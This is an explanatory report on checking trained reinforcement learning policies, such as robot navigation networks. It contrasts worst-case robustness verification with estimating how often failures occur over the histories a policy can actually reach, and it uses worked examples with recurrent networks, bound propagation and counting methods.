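# Robustness verification and failure frequency over a policy's own histories in reinforcement learning

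## What is being tested when a trained policy is checked?

Reinforcement learning trains software to make a series of decisions. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action from what the software has observed so far and is usually a neural network. Developers would like to use such policies in cars and electricity grids, where one bad action can do harm. A high average score in training does not rule out rare failures, so developers check the finished policy before deploying it. They may want to know two different things. Robustness verification determines whether the policy's output stays acceptable when noise or an attacker disturbs its input within stated limits. Measuring failure frequency gives the rate at which the policy fails in the situations that arise when it runs.

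### A robot in a closed loop

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) studies small policies that drive a Turtlebot 3, a cheap wheeled research robot, across a floor with obstacles to a target. At each step, the policy receives an observation of nine numbers: the angle and distance to the target, and seven distances from laser sensors spaced 30° apart, each with a range of one metre. The policy's network turns these into three scores, one for each action (move forward, turn left, turn right), and the robot takes the action with the highest score. An episode is one complete run, from a starting position until the robot reaches the target or hits an obstacle.

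The policy and its environment form a closed loop, because each action changes what the sensors pick up next. When the Turtlebot turns right by 30°, six of its seven distance readings shift over by one sensor, and only the reading at the far right is new. Some failures occur only in this loop. Amir and colleagues found policies that alternate between left and right turns forever. Each turn is harmless on its own, but after two turns the readings are the same as before, so a deterministic policy repeats the same two turns. In one simulation, adding an obstacle 30° to the robot's left changed the readings, and the robot went on to reach the target.

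The developers of an image classifier can collect a test set once and count the errors, since mistaking a cat for a dog has no effect on the next photograph. A policy has no such fixed test set, because its actions affect what it observes next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, pointed out that this dependence violates the standard assumption in statistical learning that examples are independent draws from one distribution. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) makes the same point about physical robots, which cannot jump from one state to an unrelated one, so each sample they produce depends on the one before.

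A little notation makes the dependence visible. A history is the sequence of observations and actions up to the current moment. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the probability of a run as a product in which the policy and the environment take turns. With o for observations and a for actions, it comes to

P(o₁) × π(a₁ | o₁) × P(o₂ | o₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂) × …

The π terms come from the policy and the P terms from the environment. Retraining changes the π terms, so different histories occur at different rates even in the same building with the same obstacles. If a policy never turns left at some corner, every history containing that turn has probability zero, however badly the policy would behave afterwards.

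### Why the past matters

The Turtlebot policies use only the current readings, which are not enough for many tasks. In Murphy's example of a maze, a view of a door may match many places, and each place may require a different action. An environment is partially observable when a single observation does not determine the underlying state, and the best action then depends on the whole history (*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

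Storing the whole history takes more and more memory, so designers summarize it. They can feed the network the last few observations together, or they can use a recurrent network, which compresses the history into a hidden state, a vector of fixed length that the network updates at every step. To update it, the network multiplies the new observation by one set of trained weights and the old hidden state by another, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A vector of fixed length can hold only a limited amount of information, and *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) lists this bottleneck among the limitations of recurrent designs.

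Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a robot that is simpler than the Turtlebot but has a memory. It moves one cell at a time across a square grid, from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, and senses only the neighbouring cells. About a fifth of the cells hold obstacles. Suppose the robot stands in a cell with an obstacle directly to the east, having arrived either from above or from the left. The observation is the same in both cases, but the hidden state is different, and the network computes its action from the observation and the hidden state together. The robot can therefore turn away from the obstacle after one route and drive into it after the other. It doesn't need a memory to avoid an obstacle it can sense, but the memory still affects its action, so testing each observation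 once is not enough.

A toy recurrent network from the same authors illustrates this with numbers. Its hidden state is a single number that starts at 0. At each step, the network adds the new observation to it and replaces a negative result with 0. The hidden state is 3 after the observations 1 and 2 but 2 after the observations 0 and 2, although the latest observation is 2 in both cases.

Some hidden states that could be fed into a network can never occur in use. Suppose that the first observation in the toy example can only be 0, 1 or 2. Then the hidden state after one step is also 0, 1 or 2, so a value of 1.7 cannot occur even though it lies within the range. A feasible history is one that can arise when the policy acts in its environment, and a feasible hidden state is one that such a history produces. Marzari and Marchesini write H for the full domain of hidden states and H* for the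 feasible ones. For a real network, H* has a complicated shape and depends on both the environment and the policy, since the policy's actions help determine which histories can arise.

### Turning a behaviour into a number

"Do not drive into the obstacle" is not yet something a program can check. The usual step is to turn it into a margin, a single number that is positive exactly when the network does not choose the undesired action. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the case of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead and the same three actions as the Turtlebot. Safety requires that the better of the two turning scores exceed the forward score, so the margin is

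max(left, right) − forward.

With scores of 1.4 for left, 2.3 for right and 2.0 for forward, the margin is 0.3 and the robot turns. If the forward score rises to 2.5, the margin is −0.2 and the robot hits the obstacle. A margin of zero or less is a violation, so a tie counts against the policy. Marzari explains in *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* that, in practice, one adds a final layer to the network that computes the margin as its only output, so the check only has to determine the sign of that output.

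The margin is measured in the network's own units of score, not in distance from the obstacle. It applies only where the behaviour applies, so this formula has no use in an empty corridor, where driving forward is right. It also covers only one decision at a time. A Turtlebot that turns left and right forever in front of an obstacle has a positive collision margin at every step but never gets anywhere. Marzari and colleagues describe a more worrying version of the same problem, in which a policy is robust at each step but still ends in an unsafe state because small errors add up over a long run.

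### Two questions about one policy

The robustness question is whether the margin is positive for one particular input, or sequence of inputs, and for every other input within a perturbation radius ε of it, where ε is the largest change allowed to each number. The frequency question is how often the margin is zero or negative when the policy runs in its environment and produces histories at their natural rates.

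The toy network shows that the answers can have little to do with each other. Let the margin be the hidden state after two observations, minus 2.5. For the sequence 1, 2, the hidden state is 3 and the margin is 0.5. The robustness question for this sequence is only whether the margin stays positive when each observation can be off by up to ε. With ε = 0.2, the worst case is 0.8 followed by 1.8, which gives a hidden state of 2.6 and a margin of 0.1, so the verdict holds. With ε = 0.3, the worst case is 0.7 followed by 1.7, which gives a margin of −0.1, so the verdict does not hold.

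Suppose now that the second observation is always 2, and that the first is 0 in one run out of a hundred. In those runs the hidden state is 2 and the margin is −0.5, so the failure frequency is 1% even with perfect sensors and no attacker. The robustness result for ε = 0.2 was correct, but it covered only sequences close to 1, 2, and the sequence 0, 2 is not one of them. The failure frequency alone is also not enough to work out how much sensor noise the sequence 1, 2 can tolerate.

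Marzari and Marchesini drew this contrast explicitly in May 2026. They observe that existing tools for recurrent networks bound the effect of disturbed inputs on the output, typically by passing whole ranges of values through the network. They aim instead to measure "how often undesired behaviors arise over the set of policy-induced feasible histories", and propose a sampling method called RNN-ProVe. A survey they wrote with Bartocci in July 2026 lists recurrent policies among the field's open challenges. It does not settle how to describe the feasible histories without either listing them all or enclosing them in a set that is far too large. Because Marzari and Marchesini wrote both papers, the survey is hardly independent evidence that others in the field see the problem the same way.

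Interest in failure frequency predates the May paper. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) already separates finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure, and it connects the last of these with acceptance and certification. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) similarly distinguishes finding individual failures, proving correctness, and estimating failure probability. The May paper adds the case of a policy with a memory, where it is hard even to decide which internal states to test.

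### Yes or no, a share, a probability

Checks of robustness and checks over histories can each give either a yes-or-no answer or a percentage. For histories, a yes-or-no check can ask whether any feasible hidden state, together with a given observation, leads to a violation. Marzari and Marchesini define this problem before they move on to quantities. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) covers formal verification of neural networks with memory, with requirements written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about whole sequences of events, such as "a collision never happens".

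In the toy example, the answer to the yes-or-no question is yes, because the history that begins with 0 leads to a violation. A second kind of answer is the share of feasible histories that fail. There are three feasible histories, beginning with 0, 1 and 2, and one of them fails, so the share is a third. For real networks, whose hidden states are vectors of continuous numbers, Marzari and Marchesini define the share as the volume of feasible hidden states that lead to a violation, divided by the volume of the whole domain. This report calls such a share a violation rate. A third kind of answer is the probability that a run produces a failing history. In the toy example this happens in one run out of a hundred, so the failure frequency is 1%, although the violation rate is 33%. The two would be equal if all three histories arose equally often.

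The Turtlebot experiments contain two of these kinds of answer about the same policies. Amir and colleagues trained a large number of policies with three standard algorithms and kept 780, all with a success rate of at least 96% in training, which is a frequency counted over episodes. They then got a yes-or-no answer for each policy using Marabou, a program that searches for an input that breaks a given rule. The rule was that the policy must not drive forward when an obstacle is close in front, or slightly to one side, and the robot has room to turn. Marabou found sensor readings that broke this rule for 752 of the 780 policies. Only two policies passed both this rule and three others against turning on the spot forever.

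These queries covered a broad class of situations, whereas a robustness check would cover a small neighbourhood of one reading, but in both, one bad input is enough for a failure. The two results are compatible, because a success rate of 96% leaves room for failures in up to one episode in 25, and a single combination of readings may turn up very rarely. Amir and colleagues justify the broad query by noting that a robot without a map can run into any arrangement of obstacles. They also reproduced some of the bad behaviour on a physical Turtlebot, so not all the counterexamples were artefacts of the search. How often a policy would meet its own counterexample depends on whether the frequency is measured per decision or per episode. A robot that makes hundreds of decisions in an episode can have a tiny failure frequency per decision and a large one per episode.

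## What does robustness verification prove?

To set up a robustness check, a developer supplies a network f that outputs the margin, a set C of allowed inputs, and the requirement that f(x) be positive for every x in C. The Turtlebot queries had this form too, with a much larger C. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, take C to be a box around a chosen input x₀:

C = {x : every number in x lies within ε of the same number in x₀}

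For the Turtlebot, x₀ could be the nine numbers it observes with an obstacle straight ahead, and ε the largest error to expect in each. The requirement holds if the margin is above zero everywhere in the box. For a recurrent policy, x₀ is a sequence of observations, each with its own box. Marzari and Marchesini start from a fixed hidden state and check the margin after the last observation.

Verifiers analyze all the points in the box together. Testing individual points can show that the requirement fails, but it cannot prove that the requirement holds, because even if a million points pass, a violation may lie between them. Checking only the corners is not enough either, because the margin can be lowest inside the box. Some verifiers use a constraint solver to search for a violation, and others calculate bounds on the margin.

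### Searching for a violating input

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) expresses the network as a list of equations and inequalities. It adds the limits on the inputs and the condition that the requirement fails, which here means a margin of zero or less. A solver then searches for values that satisfy the whole list. Any values it finds include an input that breaks the requirement. If it proves that no such values exist, the requirement holds on the whole box.

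Reluplex applies to networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. The weighted sums between the units are linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, handles long lists of linear constraints well. The ReLUs are harder to handle because each one is linear only once it is known to be active (passing its input on) or inactive (giving 0), and n units have 2ⁿ combinations of these states, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Reluplex delays choosing between the two states for as long as it can. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output to differ from the value its input should give, and corrects these mismatches one at a time.

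Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input x and two hidden units, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output is their sum. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let the requirement be that the output stays below 0.5. Reluplex looks for a violation, so it needs an output of at least 0.5:

1. All values start at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two hidden units, so Reluplex raises the first unit's output to 0.5.
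3. That unit's input is still 0, which does not fit an output of 0.5, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 as well.
4. The unit's input must equal x, so x becomes 0.5. The second unit then receives −0.5 and correctly gives 0.

Every constraint now holds, and x = 0.5 is a counterexample. Reluplex found it without ever having to decide whether a unit was active.

When Reluplex has to keep repairing the same ReLU, it splits the problem in two, with the unit active in one part and inactive in the other. Katz and colleagues split after five repairs. They also narrowed the range of each variable during the search, and often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units determined the state of all the others. Marabou, the program that Amir and colleagues used on the Turtlebot policies, extends Reluplex.

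A larger box can make the search much slower. On a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 around one input never altered the advice, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

### Pushing bounds through the layers

Bound propagation starts at the inputs and computes a range for each unit in turn. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 in the same small network, and the output must stay below 1.2, so the margin is 1.2 minus the output. Each of the two hidden units lies between 0 and 1, so bound propagation puts their sum between 0 and 2 and the margin between −0.8 and 1.2. But the output is the absolute value of x, which is at most 1, so the true margin is never below 0.2. The calculation gives −0.8 because it allows both units to equal 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

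A range of this kind is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every margin that can occur and possibly others that cannot. If the whole range is above zero, the requirement holds. If the whole range is at or below zero, every input in the box is a violation. Marzari and colleagues use the verdict "violate" only for this second case when they define verification by bounds. A range that contains both positive and negative values, like the one from −0.8 to 1.2, does not show whether the requirement holds.

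The verifier can then split the range at x = 0 and bound each half separately. If x is at least 0, the second hidden unit gives 0, the output is at most 1, and the margin is at least 0.2. If x is negative, the first hidden unit gives 0 and the same bounds hold. Both halves pass, so the requirement holds for the whole range. This procedure is called branch and bound. A verifier can split the input region, or it can split on the state of a ReLU, as Reluplex does. In this example, both methods give the same two cases.

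Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Instead of a range with fixed ends, a method called CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the unit's input z can lie anywhere from l (below zero) to u (above zero), the lines are

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper lines for the two units are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds them, x cancels out and the sum is 1. The output is therefore at most 1 and the margin at least 0.2, without any splitting. In larger networks the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up, and the verifier has to split after all.

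The α in the name of the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, stands for these slopes, which the tool adjusts to make the bounds as tight as possible. The β comes from Wang and colleagues, whose method uses the assumptions made in splitting to tighten the bounds further. Assuming that one unit is active also restricts the inputs to all the other units, but earlier versions of CROWN could not use that information. For example, they might bound x + y without using an assumption that x − y is at least 0. Wang and colleagues add a term to the bound for each assumption, weighted by a number β. Any β of zero or more gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop adjusting at any time without risking a false proof. On three image classifiers, with a limit of one hour per problem, their method took between 6 and 118 seconds on average, while an older method that solved a linear program after every split took about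 40 minutes or more.

For a policy with several actions, bounds on the individual scores can also rule out some of the actions. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) uses α,β-CROWN to find a set that contains every action an attacker could make the policy choose. Suppose that, within the box, the forward score lies between 1.0 and 1.6, left between 1.8 and 2.4, and right between 1.5 and 2.0. The policy cannot choose forward there, because the highest score for forward is below the lowest score for left. The bounds don't rule out left or right, but they may be loose, and the policy may in fact always turn left.

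### Sound, complete and sometimes too slow

A verifier is sound if its verdicts are always correct, so it never certifies a network that has a violation in the box. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete, since they may never reach a verdict. Katz and colleagues prove that Reluplex is both sound and complete, and Wang and colleagues prove the same of β-CROWN with splitting on ReLUs. Splitting must end because a network has finitely many units, and the problem is linear once the state of every unit is fixed.

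With limited time, even a complete verifier can leave some cases undecided. Wang and colleagues checked a small network for handwritten digits on 1,000 images. They proved it robust on 69.9% of the images, and counterexamples showed that the true figure was at most 84.2%. They found neither a proof nor a counterexample for the remaining 14.3%.

There is a theoretical reason to expect hard cases. Katz and colleagues show that finding a violating input is NP-complete, by translating a well-known logic problem, 3-SAT, into a neural network. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses with three true-or-false terms each, and asks whether some assignment makes at least one term true in every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

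1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

This is 1 if any term is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results, and the sum equals the number of clauses exactly when all of them are true. A verifier that can tell whether the network ever reaches that sum has therefore solved the logic problem. (Katz and colleagues add further units to deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

A fast method for every verification problem would thus give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Whether verification can be done in polynomial time is the P versus NP question, which remains open, so NP-hardness does not prove that verification needs exponential time. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier.

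*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how verification tools performed in a yearly competition. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track within the time limits, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Marabou did not take part. Almost a third of the problems involve classifying sentences, and many others involve images, so these scores are limited evidence of how well the tools work on policies.

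The competition also shows that software can give wrong answers even when its method has been proved sound. The organisers marked 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the tool in fourth place, as incorrect or lacking a counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples, because anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof goes unnoticed until someone finds a real counterexample. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the boundary can stop being one when details of how the network runs change. Katz and colleagues kept rounding errors in Reluplex small but say that this does not guarantee soundness. A certificate for a margin only just above zero therefore deserves some caution.

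Marzari and colleagues compare tools on reinforcement learning policies. Their tasks include balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and bringing one aircraft into formation with another. All the networks are fully connected ReLU networks without memory, and each problem concerns sensor noise at a single decision. Many tools perform similarly on ACAS Xu, but on the other tasks, bound propagation outperforms exact solvers as the number of problems grows. Marzari and colleagues single out α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl, a toolbox that Marzari helped develop, but still recommend exact solvers for debugging, where a developer wants a concrete counterexample to study.

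### Bounds in a network with a memory

Several of the tools accept recurrent networks, but the competition report's benchmark overview lists none. Marzari and Marchesini show how interval bounds work for recurrent networks with their toy network, in which every weight is 1. The hidden state starts at 0, and the inputs are 1 and then 2. The output is the final hidden state, which this time only has to be positive.

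With ε = 1, the first input lies in [0, 2] and the second in [1, 3]. The hidden states h₁ and h₂ after the two steps are

h₁ = ReLU(0 + [0, 2]) = [0, 2]

h₂ = ReLU([0, 2] + [1, 3]) = [1, 5].

The output is at least 1, so the network passes. With ε = 2, the first input lies in [−1, 3] and the second in [0, 4], which gives

h₁ = ReLU(0 + [−1, 3]) = [0, 3]

h₂ = ReLU([0, 3] + [0, 4]) = [0, 7].

The lower bound is now 0, which is not positive, so there is no certificate. The bound is exact in this case, because setting both inputs to 0 is allowed and produces an output of 0, which counts as a violation. For any ε below 2, the second input is always positive and the network passes.

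The intervals are exact here because nothing in the calculation depends on the same input twice. Suppose instead that two hidden units both copy an input x that lies between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but the intervals only restrict each unit to [0, 1], which allows a difference anywhere from −1 to 1. Linear bounds written in terms of x would give the correct difference of 0, but they too become loose wherever a ReLU could be either active or inactive.

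In a recurrent network, each step's range is computed from the loose range of the step before. For example, a third unit could start at 0 and, at each step, add the difference between the two copies to its value, replacing a negative result with 0. Its true value is always 0, but its interval is [0, 1] after one addition, [0, 2] after two and [0, 10] after ten. If the margin is 2.5 minus this unit, the bounds certify the network for up to two additions but not for more, although the true margin is always 2.5.

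One remedy is to unroll the network by copying it once for every time step, which makes one long network without a memory. The verifier can then split on the units in all the copies, but according to Marzari and Marchesini, the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Another remedy is to look for an invariant, a condition on the hidden state that remains true at every step, so the number of steps no longer matters. Good invariants are hard to find for non-linear networks, and the results are often too conservative.

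Even with tighter bounds, the histories covered by a robustness check would differ from the feasible ones. Each observation has its own box, and the check treats the boxes as independent. This makes sense for sensor noise, which can affect each reading separately, but less sense if the boxes are supposed to represent different routes the robot might have taken. When the Turtlebot turns, most of its distance readings shift over by one sensor, but independent boxes also allow sequences in which they do not. The check also keeps later observations close to their original values, whereas in a closed loop, a disturbance to the first observation could change the robot's action and lead to very different observations afterward.

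### Random noise on one input

A worst-case check can fail because of a tiny corner of the box that random noise would almost never hit. Some methods therefore bound the probability of a violation under noise. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues mention PROVEN and randomized smoothing as early examples. Randomized smoothing runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. They criticize these early methods for either making restrictive assumptions about the noise or focusing on classification. PT-LiRPA, a newer method by Marzari and other colleagues, combines linear bounds with probabilistic reasoning and does not assume a specific kind of noise.

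Such a result is a probability, so it is easy to mistake for a failure frequency. The toy network shows the difference. Let the margin again be the final hidden state minus 2.5, and let each observation in the sequence 1, 2 have an independent random error, spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3. The hidden state is 3 plus the two errors, so a violation occurs when the errors add up to −0.5 or less. The possible pairs of errors form a square with sides of 0.6, and the pairs that cause a violation form a triangle in one corner with two sides of 0.1. The probability of a violation is

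(0.1 × 0.1 / 2) / (0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 1.4%.

The failure frequency of this network with perfect sensors was 1%, because one run in a hundred began with the observation 0. This is close to the 1.4% probability for the sequence 1, 2 only by coincidence. If ten runs in a hundred began with 0, the failure frequency would rise to 10%. The probability for the sequence 1, 2 would still be 1.4%, because it measures the effect of noise on that sequence regardless of how often the sequence occurs.

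### What a certificate leaves open

Some certificates do not show that the policy's original action was acceptable. Katz and colleagues call a network locally robust at an input if its answer stays the same throughout the box. A policy that always drives forward is therefore locally robust at every input, even when there is a wall ahead. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the largest safe disturbance as zero if the policy is already unsafe without any disturbance. Checking the margin also avoids it, because the box contains x₀, but this check rules out only the action that the developer wrote into the margin. If max(left, right) − forward is positive, a Turtlebot will not drive into the obstacle ahead of it, but it may turn towards another obstacle on its left.

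A certificate also does not show that the input ever occurs. The developer chooses x₀ and ε, and the verifier uses only the network and the box. If x₀ comes from a recorded run, it has occurred at least once, but other points in the box may correspond to no possible arrangement of obstacles. A counterexample can likewise be a real error of the network at an input the robot will never meet. Checking more inputs does not solve this. If a policy passes at 990 of 1,000 chosen inputs, its failure frequency could still be almost anything, because the other ten may come up constantly or never.

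Finally, a certificate for one decision does not cover what happens afterwards. A car's policy may choose to brake 20 metres from a wall whatever the sensor noise, but the car will still hit the wall if it is going too fast. Whether it can stop depends on its speed, its brakes and the road, and the network need not include any of these. To follow the consequences from one decision to the next, Wu and colleagues have to add a simulator of the environment.

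## What share of the histories a policy can reach leads to failure?

A verifier can stop as soon as it finds one violation, so its verdict is the same whether one input in the box fails or nearly all of them do. Marabou found counterexamples for 752 of the 780 Turtlebot policies, but a developer can't tell from this which of the 752 is the least bad. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, ask how many inputs fail rather than whether any do. The # sign usually marks the counting version of a yes-or-no problem.

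### Counting the inputs that fail

For a network without a memory, the violation rate is

(number of allowed inputs that cause a violation) / (number of allowed inputs).

Marzari and colleagues round each input to a fixed number of decimal places so that the inputs can be counted. Their exact algorithm uses an ordinary verifier to check whether any input in a box fails and whether any passes. If none fails, the box adds nothing to the count; if none passes, every input in it counts; and if some fail and some pass, the algorithm cuts the box in half and checks each half the same way. In one example, a small network takes two numbers between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimal places, so there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible inputs. The algorithm finds 8,951 violations, a violation rate of 87.7%.

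The method is slow because the border between passing and failing inputs usually runs at an angle to the sides of the boxes, so the algorithm has to keep cutting boxes along the whole border. Networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units took more than three hours each. With five inputs, the algorithm did not finish within 24 hours.

A faster algorithm from the same paper, CountingProVe, follows only one branch of the search. It makes each cut at the median of a sample of violations, so about half the violations lie on each side, and picks a side at random. After ten cuts, about one violation in 1,024 is left. The algorithm counts the remaining violations exactly and multiplies the count by 1,024. One run can be far off if the cuts are uneven, but the average over all random choices is correct because each violation survives each cut with probability one half.

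To get a lower bound, CountingProVe repeats the procedure t times, divides each result by 2^β and keeps the smallest value. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds 2^β times its average with probability at most 2^−β. The smallest value is too high only if all t values are, which happens with probability at most 2^−βt. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%. Applying the same procedure to the inputs that pass gives an upper bound.

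For one ACAS Xu network, the bounds on the violation rate were 2.35% and 5.22%. They took four hours to compute, whereas α,β-CROWN found a single counterexample for the same network in eight seconds. Random sampling takes less computation than the bounds if an error of up to two percentage points is acceptable. About 9,500 random inputs are enough to estimate any violation rate that closely with 99.9% confidence, however large the network is.

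A developer who wants to retrain a policy, or to block its bad actions, also needs to know where the violations are. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compare tools that describe the violating region. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took almost two hours, while the probabilistic tool RF-ProVe covered 90.5% of the region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

### From inputs to memories

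For a policy with a memory, Marzari and Marchesini fix the observation o and let the hidden state h vary. For the robot on the grid with an obstacle directly to the east, they look for the hidden states that make it drive east. If f(h, o) is the margin, the violating set is

Γ = {h in H* : f(h, o) ≤ 0}.

Marzari and Marchesini call the problem of computing the volume of this set #RNN-Verification, and state the result as a share of the volume of H. For a team of policies, they compute this share for each member and report the highest. The probability that the team fails can be higher than this figure. If two robots each fail for 2% of their memories, the reported figure is 2%, but the chance that at least one of them fails could be almost 4%.

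### Why exact counting is hard

Both counting problems are #P-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem in the class #P. In a #P problem, the task is to count the solutions, and a computer can check each proposed solution quickly.

The proof for ordinary networks uses the translation of 3-SAT into a network by Katz and colleagues. Consider the formula

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or c).

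Its network takes three inputs, a, b and c, that are each 0 or 1, computes "not a" as 1 − a, and outputs the number of true clauses. If b or c is true, both clauses are true, so the output is 2 for six of the eight possible assignments. In the other two, b and c are both false, so exactly one clause is true and the output is 1. If an output of 2 counts as a violation, the number of violations equals the number of assignments that satisfy the formula.

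This one-to-one match holds for every 3-SAT formula, so a fast algorithm for counting violations exactly would also count satisfying assignments quickly, which is known to be among the hardest problems in #P. To extend the result to recurrent networks, Marzari and Marchesini consider a single time step in which every hidden state is allowed. If the observation is fixed, the hidden state is the only remaining input, so the problem is the same as for an ordinary network.

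Marzari and Marchesini give this result as their reason for estimating the share instead of computing it. The result concerns exact counts in the worst case, and a rough estimate can be easy to get even when the exact count is not. But a rough estimate may not show whether any violation exists. Suppose a formula with 50 variables has exactly one satisfying assignment, so that the violation rate is 1 in 2⁵⁰. A random sample of 9,500 inputs will almost certainly contain no violation, and the resulting estimate of 0% will be well within two percentage points of the true rate.

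### Why feasibility matters

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, each between 0 and 1, and that for the current observation the margin is

0.5 − (h₁ − h₂).

Interval bounds allow h₁ − h₂ to range from −1 to 1, so they put the margin between −0.5 and 1.5, which is inconclusive. Sampling the unit square uniformly estimates how often violations occur. A point is a violation when h₁ exceeds h₂ by at least 0.5. These points form a right triangle in one corner of the square with two sides of length 0.5. Its area is 0.5 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.125, so about 12.5% of the samples are violations.

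Now suppose that both units store nearly the same value, so h₁ and h₂ differ by at most 0.1 in every history the policy can produce. The margin is then always at least 0.4, and no feasible memory leads to a violation. The triangle still covers 12.5% of the square, but the feasible memories lie in a narrow band along the diagonal that does not touch the triangle. Interval bounds cannot exclude the triangle because the smallest box containing the band is the whole square.

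Ignoring feasibility can also make a policy look better than it is. If h₁ − h₂ always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the feasible band has an area of 0.1, of which 0.045 lies in the violating triangle. So 45% of the feasible memories lead to a violation, but uniform sampling of the square still gives 12.5%.

### Calculating the feasible memories from a model

With a complete model of the environment, a program can calculate which memories are feasible. It starts from all permitted starting states and applies the policy and the model at each time step. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) does this for recurrent policies by unrolling the network over a fixed number of steps and passing the closed loop to a solver. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and Sun, 2021) estimates the set of states that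 a closed loop with a neural controller can reach, and also works backwards from a target set to find starting states that are guaranteed to lead to it.

Hosseini and colleagues describe the environment's state and the policy's memory together in one set of constraints. These constraints allow only combinations of the two that can occur in the model, so they would exclude the violating triangle in the first example above. In a simulated moon landing with wind, they checked whether the lander's tilt could exceed a given angle at the tenth step. The check took six to ten minutes, while the method of Akintunde and colleagues timed out from the sixth step on, with a limit of almost three hours.

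The computation time still rises steeply with the length of the run. Hosseini and colleagues found that it grew almost exponentially with the number of steps in a task where several robots have to spread out over a set of landmarks. They also proved that no algorithm can settle every question about runs of unlimited length. But for one policy that balances a pole on a cart, they proved in about ten seconds that the pole stays up forever.

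These guarantees depend on how accurate the model is. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the physics of their tasks with piecewise-linear approximations so that the solver could handle them. Their models also include what the environment may do next but not how likely each possibility is, so the result shows which memories the policy can reach but not how often it reaches them.

### Replacing the network with a small controller

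Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, avoid continuous hidden states. (A POMDP is a model of a partially observable environment.) They insert a bottleneck into the trained policy that compresses the hidden state into B units and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1. This leaves at most 3^B memories, or 27 for three units. They run the modified policy in simulation and record which memories occur and which observations and actions lead from one to the next. The result is a finite-state controller, essentially a table that gives the action probabilities and the next memory for each situation.

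The controller and a model of the environment together form a Markov chain, which moves between finitely many states with known probabilities. A program can then calculate the exact probability of reaching a target or hitting an obstacle by solving linear equations. In a navigation task with 160,000 states, Carr and colleagues obtained a controller with nine memory states that has a 0.98 probability of reaching its target without a collision. The whole process took more than two hours.

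If the controller fails the requirement, the researchers look at its choices in the critical situations. Nearly random choices suggest that the network needs more training there. If the choices are definite but wrong, the controller probably needs more memory to tell different histories apart.

The calculated probability applies to the controller, and the original network may behave differently. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) measures how much performance is lost in the conversion. On the largest single model, with 520,000 states, the networks reached the goal in about 61% of simulated runs on average, and the controllers extracted from them had an exact probability of about 58%. The loss was larger in some tasks where one policy had to work across a family of environments. In one of these, the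 loss disappeared when Hudák and colleagues let the extracted model keep a continuous memory, so the small number of memories had caused it.

In the 3^B scheme, the number of memories grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state. Marzari and Marchesini object to this kind of abstraction for that reason, but Hudák and colleagues let the user choose the number of memories directly, and three were usually enough. A developer can also deploy the controller in place of the network, so that the calculation applies to the system in use. The calculation still requires a model of the environment that is small and accurate enough to analyze.

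### Learning to recognise feasible memories

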